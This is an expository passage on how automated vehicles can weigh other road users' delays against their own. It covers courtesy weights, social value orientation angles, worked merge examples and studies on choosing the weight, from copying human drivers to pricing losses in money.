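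Courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time among drivers entering a US roundabout with stop signs, 31% at a US roundabout with yield signs and 14% at a German roundabout with yield signs. The higher figure at stop signs suggests that the method counts some obedience to the law as courtesy, since a driver who stops at a stop sign also avoids disrupting other people's plans. The difference between the countries is weak evidence about culture because it comes from one yield-sign roundabout in each country, with about 25 pairs of drivers at both.

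### Whose losses count

Even with an agreed baseline, the vehicle's choice can depend on whose losses count. The merge example can show this if the baseline is traffic without the automated vehicle and we add one car queued behind that vehicle on the ramp.

| Option | Vehicle's delay | Follower's delay | Queued car's delay | Total without the queued car | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
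| Cut in | 0 s | 4 s | 0 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Merge into a larger gap | 2 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s |
| Wait | 6 s | 0 s | 6 s | 6 s | 12 s |

The larger gap has the lowest total if only the follower counts, but cutting in has the lowest total if the queued car counts too. The follower then loses four seconds instead of one because of the queued car's driver, whom she may never see.

Counting still more people can change the answer back. If the follower's braking for the cut-in delays two drivers behind her by one second each, the total delay from cutting in is six seconds. If taking the larger gap doesn't delay those two drivers, its total is still five seconds, which makes it the better choice again.

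A designer can leave out anyone whose loss is the same under every option, because that loss cannot change how the options rank. The designer should count everyone else, stopping only when the differences left out are too small to matter. Researchers often count only losses within the study area. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), for instance, defines social cost as the total delay of all vehicles within a weaving ramp, where entering and exiting traffic cross paths. That total could omit the delay of a driver held up by a queue before she reaches the ramp.

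The result also depends on whether losses are counted per vehicle or per person. If the follower is a bus with 20 people and every other vehicle has one, the totals become 80, 24 and 12 person-seconds, and the automated vehicle should wait. Counting people instead of vehicles seems fairer when time is the only loss, but an automated vehicle often can't tell how many people are in the car behind it.

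### Pedestrians and cyclists

A cost function learned from car drivers is unlikely to measure well what pedestrians and cyclists lose. A pedestrian who steps back from a crosswalk as a car passes may lose only a second, but she may also be frightened and lose confidence that cars will stop. A courtesy term for pedestrians should include how close the vehicle came and how fast it was going, as well as the delay.

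A vehicle can inconvenience a cyclist by staying behind her. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means briefly entering the oncoming lane. It assumes that the cyclist tolerates a car within 8 meters of her for at most 5 seconds. If the car follows at 6 meters for 20 seconds, it exceeds that limit by 15 seconds, but a courtesy term based on delay is still zero. The continuing baseline would make this worse by treating the close following as normal.

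Overtaking a cyclist may require breaking a traffic rule. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses a scene in which double solid lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is visibly empty. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), only one of the experts consulted explicitly said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Experts who expected it to overtake often cited efficiency, which mostly concerns people in cars. A designer who counts only delay would share that emphasis. The vehicle could reduce the conflict by dropping back to more than 8 meters behind the cyclist until it can pass with plenty of room, though drivers behind it would still lose time.

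### Courtesy to several people at once

The courtesy term extends to several people by giving each person $j$ a weight and a baseline:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \sum_j \lambda_j \max\big(0,\; C_j - C_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

In MOBIL, one driver's gain can cancel another's loss. A separate floor for each person prevents this. Sun and colleagues tested courtesy toward only one human at a time and acknowledge that being courteous to everyone is difficult. They argue that penalizing only added inconvenience helps somewhat, since the vehicle doesn't have to maximize everyone's welfare.

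A system that minimizes the sum of people's losses can still impose a large loss on one person to spare several others a small one. Working in gridworlds, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) offer an alternative in *Be Considerate*. Each person has their own "caring coefficient," and the system's reward can depend on either the sum of the others' outcomes or the outcome of whoever ends up worst off.

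If the vehicle's own delay counts in the same way, the longest individual delay in the merge with the queued car is 4 seconds for cutting in, 2 for taking the larger gap and 6 for waiting. The vehicle would therefore take the larger gap under the worst-off rule, but cut in if it minimized the sum of the delays. However, the worst-off rule doesn't account for how many drivers are delayed, so it would allow a hundred drivers to lose three seconds each to keep one driver from losing four.

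Designers who use the formula in *Be Considerate* should also check whether their outcomes are positive or negative. The formula multiplies each person's outcome by her coefficient and then takes the minimum. A larger coefficient therefore gives her more protection when outcomes are negative, like delays, but less when they are positive, because it makes her outcome look better than it is.

Another approach is to keep the sum but count people more as they wait longer. Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a central controller that can tell automated cars on a main road to stop and let side-road traffic go. For each vehicle that gets through the intersection after a travel time of $\tau$ seconds, the controller earns

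$$0.946 + 0.0027\,\tau$$

The controller's reward is 1.00 for a car that took 20 seconds and 1.22 for one that took 100 seconds, which discourages it from leaving a single car waiting at the side road indefinitely. Making cars wait doesn't increase its discounted reward, because later rewards are discounted by about 2% per second, which outweighs the increase.

In simulated traffic of 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles an hour, 10% of them automated, the share of side-road vehicles that got through rose from 74.3% to 95.6%, and their median travel time fell by 61%. The automated cars on the main road took about 13 seconds longer on average and held up some of the human drivers behind them, although the average travel time for human drivers on the main road hardly changed. Main-road drivers had priority, so the delays to the human drivers are losses when measured against a right-of-way baseline, but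 in the sum a larger gain outweighs them.

Counting everyone's losses does not guarantee a lower total, because other drivers respond to the space a considerate vehicle leaves. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that a mix of altruistic and selfish traffic can produce more congestion than selfish traffic alone. The potential harm is greatest when each makes up half. This result concerns route choice in the worst case, and *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) examines when altruistic drivers are certain to help. A similar effect could occur in a merge if the gap a courteous vehicle leaves for the follower attracts a third driver, who cuts in and makes the follower brake anyway.

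## Weighting self and others by social value orientation

The courtesy weight can be any number from zero up, and it is hard to tell from a weight of 0.6 or 4 how considerate a vehicle will be. Many researchers express the same balance between self and others as an angle, called the vehicle's social value orientation (SVO). At 0 degrees only the vehicle's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both parties' rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other party's reward counts. The idea comes from experiments in which people divide money or points between themselves and someone else.

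### How psychologists measure it

Social psychologists have worked on SVO since the 1960s, according to *Social Propensities* (2017). *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) follows a 1968 paper by Messick and McClintock in defining SVO as the weight a person gives to her own and others' outcomes when those outcomes depend on each other. If her own payoff is on the horizontal axis and the other person's is on the vertical axis, her preference is a direction from the origin, which can be expressed as an angle. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on automated merging, credits this geometry to Griesinger and colleagues.

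The slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, estimates the angle from six choices. In one of them, a person keeps any amount $x$ between 50 and 100, and a stranger gets $150 - x$. If $\bar A_s$ is the average amount she keeps over the six choices and $\bar A_o$ the average she gives, her score is

$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar A_o - 50}{\bar A_s - 50}\right)$$

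De Matos Fernandes and colleagues surveyed 495 Dutch adults, who on average kept 84.7 and gave 68.8. Someone with those averages has a social value orientation of about 28 degrees.

| Orientation | What the person maximizes | Angle in theory | Slider score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | The other's outcome | 90° | Above 57° |
| Prosocial | The joint outcome | 45° | 22° to 57° |
| Individualistic (selfish) | Her own outcome | 0° | −12° to 22° |
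| Competitive | Her lead over the other | −45° | Below −12° |

The last two columns differ because the six choices cover only part of the circle. A perfect altruist scores 61 degrees, and a perfect competitor scores −16. A designer therefore shouldn't copy a questionnaire score into a driving reward.

Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people with three measures. On average, the measures classed 59% as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and only a few as competitive. In a separate group of 100, people with higher angles were more likely to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The correlation was only 0.24, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. Driving resembles the questionnaire much less than that game does, so the angle may be an even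 weaker predictor of how someone merges.

### The merge at different angles

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, put the angle $\varphi$ into an agent's reward:

$$r = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

If the follower is the only other party in the merge example and each party loses one point per second of delay, cutting in gives the vehicle a reward of 0 and the follower a reward of −4. Taking the larger gap gives them −2 and −1, and waiting gives them −6 and 0.

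| Option | −45° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | **2.83** | **0** | −2.83 | −4 |
| Merge into a larger gap | −0.71 | −2 | **−2.12** | −1 |
| Wait | −4.24 | −6 | −4.24 | **0** |

The vehicle's choice changes where two options tie. Cutting in ties with the larger gap when

$$-4\sin\varphi = -2\cos\varphi - \sin\varphi, \quad\text{so}\quad \tan\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi = 33.7^\circ$$

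Taking the larger gap ties with waiting when $\tan\varphi = 4$, at $\varphi = 76.0$ degrees. The vehicle cuts in when $\varphi$ is between 0 and 33.7 degrees, takes the larger gap between 33.7 and 76.0 degrees, and waits above 76.0 degrees.

At −45 degrees, the follower's delay raises the vehicle's reward, so delaying her by eight seconds is rewarded more than delaying her by four, even if the vehicle gains no time. Such angles can still be useful for simulated opponents. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) describes drivers as more competitive and antagonistic as the angle approaches −90 degrees. *RACE-SM* uses only angles from 0 to 90 degrees in the reward for its merging vehicle.

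### An angle needs a common unit

Those thresholds hold only if both rewards use the same unit. If the designer measures the vehicle's delay in seconds but the follower's in tenths of a second, the follower's losses become ten times as large in the formula. Multiplying the follower's reward by $k$ divides the tangent at each threshold by $k$.

| Unit for the follower's delay | Cut in | Larger gap | Wait | Choice at 45° |
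|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of seconds | Below 81.5° | 81.5° to 88.6° | Above 88.6° | Cut in |
| Seconds | Below 33.7° | 33.7° to 76.0° | Above 76.0° | Larger gap |
| Tenths of a second | Below 3.8° | 3.8° to 21.8° | Above 21.8° | Wait |

A vehicle "at 45 degrees" could therefore do any of the three. Few designers would make this mistake with two delays, but it is easy to miss when one reward measures acceleration and the other speed. The designer should first convert both rewards to a common unit, such as seconds of delay, and always report the angle together with the two rewards.

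The same problem arises when there are several other people. *SocialTraj* (2025), a method for predicting vehicles' paths, puts the aggregate reward of the surrounding agents on the vertical axis. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* uses the delay that one more vehicle adds to the whole system. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) averages over the neighboring vehicles instead. If the merging vehicle had four neighbors and only the follower lost time, averaging would divide her loss by four, and the vehicle would cut in at any orientation angle up to 69.4 degrees.

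### Converting the angle into a courtesy weight

Dividing the SVO reward by $\cos\varphi$ doesn't change which option is best, as long as the angle is above −90 and below 90 degrees. The reward becomes

$$r_{\text{self}} + \tan(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

The courtesy term does the same with its weight $\lambda$, provided that the baseline is fixed and no plan leaves the human better off than the baseline. The two methods then make the same choices when

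$$\lambda = \tan\varphi$$

An angle of 45 degrees corresponds to a weight of 1. In the right-turn example with a baseline of 3, the vehicle yielded at any weight above 0.6, or an angle above 31 degrees. If some plan leaves the other road user better off than the baseline, the methods can lead to different choices, because only the SVO reward counts that benefit.

Equal steps in the angle also do not produce equal steps in the weight. Angles of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees correspond to weights of 0, 0.36, 0.84, 1.73 and 5.67. Going from 80 to 85 degrees doubles the weight to 11.4. A designer who tries evenly spaced angles will test many small weights and few large ones.

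### Estimating other drivers' angles

Schwarting and colleagues mainly used SVO to predict people. Their planner repeats five steps:

1. Observe where every vehicle is and how it is moving.
2. Update the estimate of each human driver's angle.
3. Choose an angle for the automated vehicle.
4. Find a set of plans, one per vehicle, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan.
5. Carry out the automated vehicle's part.

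Game theorists call the result of step 4 a Nash equilibrium. It includes a plan for the vehicle and a prediction of what everyone else will do. In much of traffic it is unclear who leads, so Schwarting and colleagues have the agents choose simultaneously instead of using leader-follower planning. They solve for all the plans in a single optimization, with safety requirements as constraints that every plan must meet.

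A simultaneous game doesn't make a selfish vehicle considerate. In the merge example, the vehicle cutting in and the follower slowing down are best responses to each other. These choices form an equilibrium, so the follower can still lose four seconds.

To estimate a driver's angle, the planner calculates the path she would take at each of several candidate angles, and treats an angle as more likely the more closely its path matches the one she actually takes. The estimate is only informative when the two vehicles affect each other, because a driver on an empty road gives no evidence of how much she cares about others. In a simulated merge, the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate was inaccurate at first, converged quickly on the true angle as the automated vehicle neared the end of its lane, and drifted away again after the merge.

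Schwarting and colleagues then tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. They had used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the drivers' reward functions from the same collection of recordings. The baseline method treated other vehicles as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative squared position error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.0 |
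| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with continually estimated angles | 0.753 |

Of the 25% improvement, about 5 percentage points came from modeling the interaction, 13 from giving drivers an angle other than zero, and 7 from letting the angle change. These are squared errors, so the typical error in meters fell by only about 13%. Still, adding the angle reduced the error much more than modeling the interaction alone did, which is good evidence that a model of selfish drivers fits people on that highway poorly.

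The estimates also classed merging drivers as more competitive than drivers already on the highway, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($P<0.002$).

### Predicting selfishness and choosing it

An SVO angle can describe how selfish a human driver seems or specify how selfish the automated vehicle should be. The formula is the same in both cases, but the 25% improvement supports only the use of SVO for prediction. No automated vehicle took part in those 92 merges, so they provide no evidence that any particular angle for the vehicle would leave other people better off.

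The planner of Schwarting and colleagues takes the vehicle's own angle as an input. They suggest that a user could set it or that it could change with the situation, for instance becoming more competitive during a merge. They also say that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative vehicle. They argue that a vehicle should match human behavior so that people can predict it and respond to it safely. That is a good reason to avoid strange maneuvers, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle should copy merging drivers' competitiveness, since a vehicle that always took the larger gap would also be predictable.

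The planner by Li and colleagues uses other drivers' social value orientations to make predictions, but not in its own reward. It estimates the probability that each nearby driver is altruistic, prosocial, selfish or competitive, and updates these probabilities as it observes their driving. Its reward is zero for a predicted collision and otherwise depends only on how close the vehicle gets to its destination.

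In one simulated merge, a vehicle using the planner began to merge behind an altruistic driver. When she slowed down, it accelerated and merged ahead of her instead. She had chosen to yield, so this isn't clearly bullying. Still, a fleet of such vehicles would shift delay onto considerate drivers, because they are the safest to cut in front of.

The planner also completed all 75 merges in a test on recorded German highway traffic, often faster than the human drivers had. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the test couldn't measure any braking the planner would have caused.

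### Does the angle measure a trait or the situation?

In laboratory measurements, SVO is fairly stable over time, like a personality trait. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues measured their Dutch participants once a month for six months. Among the 230 who answered every time, the intra-class correlation was 0.78, so lasting differences between people accounted for most of the variation in scores. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which scores from two sessions correlated at 0.75 without real payoffs but only 0.35 with them.

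On the road, a driver's estimated angle can change within seconds, which is probably too fast to reflect a change in character. In one recorded merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, both drivers looked selfish two seconds in, and the driver on the highway left the other car no room. Three seconds later she dropped back and looked more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, she closed the gap and looked selfish again.

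Part of the explanation may be that the model misrepresents what drivers want. Suppose the ramp driver in the merge example is human and late, so each second matters three times as much to her as usual. She then switches to the larger gap at a tangent of 2 instead of 2/3, so she cuts in at any angle up to 63.4 degrees. An observer who sees her cut in and assumes that her time has the usual value would conclude that her angle is below 33.7 degrees. Merging drivers all face the end of their lane, which may be why they looked competitive.

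*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios, raises the related objection that drivers usually can't see one another's goals, so a driver's concern for others can only apply to things she can infer, such as their safety and comfort. It also objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about herself or others. Halving both weights in the SVO formula to represent a reckless driver changes the best plan only if the reward includes another term. For example, if a separate term for arriving quickly keeps its full weight, the driver will take more risks with everyone's safety, including her own.

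Drivers' preferences themselves may also change. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, study how people's concern for someone responds to that person's intentions or past behavior. A driver who has just let one car in may feel differently about the next driver, especially one who forced their way in.

*SocialTraj* assumes that each vehicle's angle stays constant over a short interaction. This simplifies the estimation and may often be close enough, but the drop in error from 0.821 to 0.753 suggests that the assumption loses some accuracy in merges. It is safest for a planner to treat an estimated angle as a description of what a driver is doing now, and not as a reason to expect her to yield a minute later.

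### Angles that add up to 90 degrees

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, calculate the angle at every instant. They had 96 people play 3,456 short games in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both tried to cross an intersection first. Players lost points for changing speed and earned 50 for passing first. A crash left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

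A player's angle depended on the two parties' speeds and the distances they had traveled. The faster a player moved relative to the other, the more selfish she looked. Because pedestrians are slower, the researchers had to scale the pedestrian's speeds by a factor of two, which is another example of the unit problem. The measure also can't distinguish concern for the other player from fear, so a pedestrian who slows down to avoid losing 150 points looks altruistic.

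The two players' angles were still informative when considered together. In the best games, they soon added up to about 90 degrees, because one player went ahead while the other yielded. In games that ended in a crash, the sum stayed below 90. If this carries over to real roads, a vehicle should adjust its angle to each encounter, being more assertive when the other person is holding back and more yielding when she isn't.

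Yang and colleagues also tested a policy based on this idea in games with people. They gave a large language model three principles: make the outcome easy to predict, complement the other player's angle, and respect whichever player has the advantage in position or speed. They then trained a smaller, faster policy to copy the model's decisions. When this policy played with people, the combined score was 43% higher than in games between two people and nearly four times as high as with a policy trained to copy the model without the principles. The human partners also did better with it than with any alternative.

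This is more relevant than the 25% improvement to choosing a vehicle's angle, but the complementary angle was only one of the three principles. The combined score was also just 12% higher than that of a policy based on a simple instruction to prioritize avoiding collisions over passing first. Caution alone could therefore explain most of the gain over the version without the principles.

When identical policies played each other, the versions that ignored who had the advantage scored worse. Complementary angles don't determine who should go first, so a fleet of identical vehicles would need another rule, such as right of way.

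### Setting a vehicle's angle toward pedestrians

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained vehicles in encounters with one simulated pedestrian on a straight road. The vehicle's reward depended on its speed, collisions and reaching the end of the road. The pedestrian's reward was proportional to her speed toward the other side, provided she was crossing in front of the vehicle. It shrank toward zero if the vehicle came very close.

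They trained separate policies at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. At 0 degrees, the vehicle sped up to keep the pedestrian from crossing. At 80 degrees, it slowed early to let her start crossing, and the average minimum distance between them was larger. None of the policies hit her in two sets of 1,000 test drives, including one in which she ignored the vehicle.

The selfish policy stopped for a pedestrian who ignored the vehicle, but accelerated toward one who was paying attention, having learned that it could intimidate that pedestrian into holding back. Such a policy would fail the bullying test if the pedestrian had priority, even though collision statistics would make it look safe.

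A high angle didn't guarantee considerate behavior either. In early training runs, even policies with angles near 90 degrees became aggressive, because the simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the vehicle rarely received the reward for letting her cross. Crosato and colleagues fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training.

The reward has two other weaknesses. First, the pedestrian's speed added up over time is the distance covered, so a pedestrian who runs across in fright contributes about as much to the vehicle's total reward as one who walks calmly. Second, the collision penalty is part of the vehicle's own reward, so the formula cuts it from 100 points to 17 at 80 degrees, and it would disappear at 90 degrees. A designer should keep the collision penalty outside the weighted sum or, like Schwarting and colleagues, make safety a constraint.

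### Saving fuel at the follower's expense

A vehicle that avoids speeding up and braking saves fuel, but it may hold up the driver behind. Wang (2024), in *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, uses SVO to balance the two. The vehicle's loss grows with the square of its acceleration, and the loss for the driver behind grows with the square of the difference between that driver's speed and a desired 30 m/s.

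In the simulation, the automated vehicle drove behind a car that replayed a recorded human drive on Highway 55 in Minnesota, which included slowing for two red lights. Simulated human drivers followed the automated vehicle.

| Vehicle's angle | Vehicle's energy measure | Follower's average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7°, "egoistic" | 445.5 | 9.81 m/s |
| 45°, "prosocial" | 467.8 | 9.85 m/s |
| 90°, "altruistic" | 477.6 | 10.44 m/s |

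Increasing the angle from 5.7 to 45 degrees raised the energy measure by 5% and the follower's speed by 0.5%. Increasing it from 45 to 90 degrees raised the energy measure by another 2% and the follower's speed by 6%. A designer who tried only the 45-degree "prosocial" setting might wrongly conclude that considerate driving uses a lot of extra fuel and achieves almost nothing.

Wang used 5.7 degrees (0.1 radians) instead of zero because the acceleration term could be much smaller than the others. If the follower drives at 10 m/s, her term is 200 points per second, while an acceleration of 1 m/s² takes half a point per second off the vehicle's reward. After the "egoistic" angle reduces her term to about a tenth, it is still 40 times as large as the vehicle's. The vehicle in the first row is therefore not truly selfish, although much of the follower's loss is unavoidable when a red light holds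 everyone up.

The differences were much larger during the 30 seconds around one of the red lights. The follower's average speed was 87% higher at 90 degrees than at 5.7 degrees, and the vehicle's energy measure was 57% higher. But getting to a red light sooner doesn't necessarily shorten her trip. If the reward were based on her arrival time instead of her speed, the vehicle would gain nothing by hurrying her toward a light that is still red when she gets there.

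## Setting the weight on other people's losses

Someone has to choose the value of a courtesy weight or an SVO angle. In the merge example, if only the follower is affected, the vehicle cuts in when the weight on her delay is below 2/3, takes the larger gap when the weight is between 2/3 and 4, and waits when it is above 4. A designer can copy the weight from human drivers, test several values with people, convert every loss to one unit, or ask passengers and the public.

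### Copying human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate how much recorded drivers care about others, as Sun and colleagues did for lane changes in California. Using that estimate as the vehicle's weight assumes that one weight can describe all the recorded drivers and that the vehicle should be as considerate as they were.

The first assumption fails when drivers differ a lot. Suppose half the drivers at a merge are aggressive, with a weight of 0.1 on the follower's delay, and half are very calm, with a weight of 5. The aggressive drivers cut in and the calm ones wait. The average weight is 2.55, so a vehicle that copies it takes the larger gap, which none of the drivers did. That happens to be a reasonable choice here, but if 90% of the drivers were aggressive, the average would be 0.59 and the vehicle would cut in. The weight it puts on the follower's delay would therefore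 depend on the mix of drivers on the road that day.

Real algorithms don't simply average the weights of the drivers they learn from, and the result can be worse than an average. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, trained a standard method on equal shares of simulated driving by selfish, prosocial and altruistic drivers. The driving was simulated because real recordings have no labels for a driver's intent. At an intersection without traffic lights, the selfish drivers reached their destination in 70% of drives, the prosocial ones in 54% and the altruistic ones in none. The vehicle trained on the mixture reached its destination in 24%. In a simpler grid world, it learned to stop before the intersection and never cross, even with no traffic.

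Koev's remedy separates the driver's own progress from her effect on others. One reward, $r_{\text{own}}$, covers progress, speed, collisions and arrival. The other, $r_{\text{impact}}$, applies only near the intersection. It is positive when the vehicle slows for approaching traffic and negative when it makes another vehicle lose speed. The designer picks an angle and uses the SVO formula, with $r_{\text{impact}}$ in place of the other party's reward, to combine the two into a target reward, $r_{\text{target}}$.

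Many different rewards can explain the same recordings, so training adds a penalty $(r - \lambda\, r_{\text{target}})^2$, where $r$ is the inferred reward and $\lambda$ sets the scale of the target. The vehicle still learns how to drive from the recordings, but the penalty favors rewards close to the designer's target.

| Target angle | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
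| 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The same recordings produced four quite different vehicles, so they did not determine the weight. Koev acknowledges that choosing the angle is a political decision rather than a matter of calibration.

The crash rates would be unacceptable on a real road at any angle. A designer should get safety from a constraint rather than from the courtesy weight, although Koev describes the step from 0 to 45 degrees as giving up nine percentage points of arrivals for six fewer points of collisions. The 90-degree vehicle mostly stands still because it earns 0.2 points per second for each approaching car while stopped, and the reward does not account for anyone waiting behind it.

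Matching how considerate human drivers are may be the wrong target, even if that could be estimated perfectly, because drivers' haste and mistakes don't justify an automated vehicle cutting in. A manufacturer's choice also affects everyone who meets one of its cars, not just the people near a single driver. Human driving is more useful for checking the result, since people may find a vehicle hard to predict if it is far more or less considerate than they expect.

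### Testing several weights with people

A designer can instead have people drive near automated vehicles that put different weights on other people's losses, and see which weight works best. This assumes that the test measures what matters to people and that they would behave the same way on the road.

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driver's license. Each participant watched a simulated two-lane road from above and steered a car with a keyboard. Their car and an automated one started in adjacent lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended, after 100 or 200 meters. The participants did not know that software drove the other car. Each person made 18 attempts, with the road length and the automated car's "selfishness factor" $\alpha$ chosen at random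 each time. The car planned to maximize

$$\alpha\, R_{\text{vehicle}} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{human}}$$

which corresponds to a courtesy weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Both rewards were for reaching the target lane without a collision.

| Selfishness factor | Courtesy weight | Human failed to change lanes | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the human counts | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
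| 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

A factor of 0.6 worked best on most measures. People merged fastest at this setting, significantly faster than with the fully selfish car ($p<0.05$), though their average reward was highest at 0.4. The automated car merged at least as quickly at 0.4 and 0.6 as when it was fully selfish, so giving weight to other people's losses did not slow it down in this task.

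With zero weight on its own goal, the car's reward favored neither lane, and the car steered back and forth at random, even after the human had finished merging. Participants rated the car least considerate at this setting. Across the other five settings, they rated it less considerate the more selfish it was.

The best value is less certain than it appears from the table. There were 325 recorded attempts, or about 54 per setting, so the difference between 4.3% and 8.3% is only two or three failures. The factor also affected both the car's actions and its predictions of the human's actions, because the planner used the same combined reward for both. At a factor of 1, the planner therefore predicted that she would help the car reach its lane and ignore her own goal. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the car did better at 0.6 because this prediction became more accurate. If so, a selfish car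 with a good model of people might have merged just as fast.

The test also left out traffic behind the two cars. People's safety ratings showed no clear pattern, perhaps because they watched from above. Training simulated vehicles at each value of the weight would allow many more trials, but it couldn't measure whether a merge frightens people.

### Converting losses to money

Knox and colleagues propose stating every outcome in a currency so a designer can add the outcomes without weighting them. The prices could come from what people would pay to get or avoid each outcome. This assumes that such prices exist and that a dollar of loss matters equally whoever bears it.

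Governments already put a price on small risks of death, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The $11.6 million was the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020.

An online driving game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough price for time. Players lost one cent for every two seconds they took, or $18 an hour. The researchers chose this rate to pay players fairly, so a designer should replace it with an estimate of what local travelers would pay to save time.

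Forced hard braking also needs a price. If one such event in a billion kills someone, then at $11.6 million per death, the risk of death costs about 1.2 cents per event. Adding 1.8 cents for injuries, damage and fright brings the price to 3 cents. The one-in-a-billion risk and the 1.8 cents are assumptions for this example. The merge with one car queued behind the automated vehicle then works out as follows.

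| Option | Total delay | Cost of delay | Cost of hard braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 4 s | 2.0¢ | 3.0¢ | 5.0¢ |
| Merge into a larger gap | 5 s | 2.5¢ | 0¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Wait | 12 s | 6.0¢ | 0¢ | 6.0¢ |

If only delay is counted, cutting in is the cheapest option by half a cent. Taking the larger gap becomes cheapest once hard braking is priced at more than that. If death were the only harm, the choice would depend on whether the risk was above or below about 1 in 2.3 billion, which nobody could measure with much confidence. Setting a price on braking therefore still takes the kind of judgment that setting the weight did, but it is an improvement because people can debate a price of 3 cents more easily than a weight of 0.6.

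Pricing lost time in money also sets the weight on other people's losses to 1, since a second costs the same whoever loses it. A designer who thinks that a driver with priority deserves more protection has to add a larger weight for that driver. Using a single price for everyone also keeps the vehicle from cutting in front of poorer drivers more readily than richer ones, as it would if each driver's time were priced at their own willingness to pay.

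Time can serve as the common unit instead. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) values a collision at the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it. At $18 an hour, $11.6 million is 2.3 billion seconds, or about 74 years. But the value that best fitted the behavior of the experiment's 27 pedestrians was three seconds. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and had an operator ready to stop it, so people had little reason to fear being hit. The model also counted a close pass as a collision. A value inferred from a safe experiment may therefore be far too low for a road.

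### Asking passengers and the public

A simple way to find out what passengers want is to watch how they drive, on the assumption that they want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was their own, which the researchers had disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

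On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p=0.012$). In each driving task, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style was closest. Copying a passenger's driving would therefore often give her a car that drives more aggressively than she wants.

The preference also varied by task, and the difference was significant in only two of the four. In one task, changing lanes behind a slowing car, several people had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and one complained that her own style left too much room.

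People who prefer a defensive car may not prefer a courteous one. Basu and colleagues scored defensiveness mainly by the distance to the car ahead and by speed and braking at intersections. Only one of their measures, the distance to the following car when merging back, involved a driver behind. A car can keep a long gap ahead and brake early, which its passenger may like, while holding up the cars behind it.

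Passengers also benefit from a low weight, because other people bear the losses. Bansal and colleagues suggest letting riders adjust the selfishness factor and note that someone might want a less considerate car when pressed for time. Koev warns that a delivery company could choose a selfish setting to save time, or a manufacturer could sell one as a "sport" mode. The need for repeat business wouldn't discourage this, since the follower isn't a customer. A regulator could set a minimum weight, as Koev suggests for dense city centers, and let passengers choose any weight above it.

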